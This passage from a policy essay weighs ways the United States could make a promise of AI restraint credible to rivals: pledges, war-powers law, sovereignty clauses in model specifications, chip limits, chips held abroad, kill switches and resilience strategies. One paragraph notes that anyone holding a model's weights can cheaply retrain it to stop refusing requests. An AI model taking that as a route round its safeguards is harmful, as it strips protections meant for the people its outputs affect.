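| Measure | Intended effect | What a rival could check |
|---|---|---|
| Public pledges and regular talks | Give evidence of current aims | The words, but not the intentions |
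| Appointing officials with a record of restraint | Makes abuse less likely | Their past conduct |
| Stronger war powers for Congress | Make a surprise attack harder to order | The law, but not whether a president would obey it |
| More oversight of secret weapons programmes | Lets more of Congress know about new AI weapons | The rules, but not the programmes |
| Sovereignty clauses in AI specifications | Tell AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty | The published text, but not how every system behaves |
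| Limits built into chips | Keep AI systems from gaining certain abilities | Perhaps the chips it knows about, after years of development |
| American chips held abroad | Let the host seize them if the United States breaks its promise | How many are there, but not how many are elsewhere |
| Weapons that work only after an enemy attack | Prevent a first strike | Very little without inspecting the whole arsenal |

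A model specification describes how a developer wants its AI to behave. A clause on sovereignty would be easy to add, and anyone could read it, but a rival would also need to know that the system followed it and that nobody had a version of the system without the clause. Anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply train it to stop refusing requests. The American government might also replace a model that refused an order, much as it replaced Anthropic with other suppliers after their dispute over military uses of Claude.

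Changes to the law would be easy to see, but presidents have often found ways around such limits. The Obama administration said in 2011 that its air strikes in Libya were not "hostilities" under the War Powers Resolution, which is meant to limit military action without the consent of Congress. The Trump administration said it needed no approval to bomb Iran in 2025. An AI attack could create new loopholes. One earlier bill covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so it would not have covered a cyberattack that disabled a country in an afternoon. Congress would also have to tighten the rules on covert action, which sometimes let a president inform only a few of its members.

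Holding chips abroad seems the most promising of these measures, because another government could count them and the United States would lose valuable hardware if it broke its word. American companies could still use the chips remotely. Money would be less suitable, since the United States could wait to get it back before breaking its word, or become so rich that it no longer cared about the loss. The host country would have to be hard for Washington to pressure and able to destroy the chips before American forces recovered them. Even then, the United States could keep enough computing power at home to make the loss bearable.

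Patell and Guest also consider automatic penalties, such as cutting the power to military data centres if the United States struck first. Their precedent is the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025 and the sanctions returned, although Russia and China refused to recognize them. A similar penalty would be much harder to impose on the strongest country, and a false alarm could leave it exposed to attack.

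Some measures meant to reassure other states could alarm them. If the United States announced strict rules for AI weapons that could disarm an enemy, China might conclude that the Americans were close to having them.

### Resilience instead of sabotage

Mazarr offers an alternative to mutual sabotage that he calls "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects. They would also watch each other closely, keep investing so that neither fell far behind, and protect their societies and data centres against attack. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and to help in some fields much earlier than in others, so neither country would suddenly be at the other's mercy. If he is wrong, the promises would be hardest to keep when they were most needed.

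Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also emphasize resilience. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare defences against new AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down. They model this strategy on the developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War.

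Resilience would help prevent an attack while the lead was growing, because a rival has less reason to bomb data centres if the bombing will not work. But it would also remove one of the few ways to restrain the leader later. Davidson suggests that allies demand "kill switches" that would let them destroy American data centres if the United States broke its promise to share AI. A data centre cannot be both safe from attack and easy for other countries to destroy. The United States will almost certainly prefer to keep its data centres safe, so its allies should not count on getting kill switches.

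In CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* (January 2026), Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen raise the broader possibility that AI might reward a grand strategy of restraint. In debates about American foreign policy, restraint usually means taking on fewer commitments abroad. Patell and Guest mean only that the United States would not use AI to threaten another country's survival. It could exercise that kind of restraint while keeping every base and alliance, or bring its troops home and still frighten China with AI.

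### Restraint as the price of a lasting lead

Monteiro thought a unipole could keep its position only by letting rising powers grow and not disturbing the status quo in their regions. Other states could punish a unipole that did otherwise by building up their forces, so its restraint would not depend on good intentions.

This reason for restraint applies while an AI lead is growing, and would still apply afterwards if rivals kept secure nuclear weapons and could still catch up economically. It would disappear if the leader could disarm them or permanently outgrow them, because the leader would then have nothing to fear from their resistance. Restraint would then depend on the leader's intentions or on earlier commitments it could no longer escape. American promises are therefore likely to be most believable if AI turns out less decisive than its most enthusiastic supporters expect.

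Monteiro's conditions are also stricter than Patell and Guest's. They ask the United States to respect other countries' sovereignty, while he thought it must also accommodate their economic growth. American limits on China's access to advanced chips help preserve the American lead, but if AI becomes a main source of growth, they are also a form of containment. A promise not to attack would do little to satisfy a Chinese government that believed the United States was trying to keep China permanently poorer and weaker. Selling China more chips would make the promise more believable, but it would also shrink the American lead.
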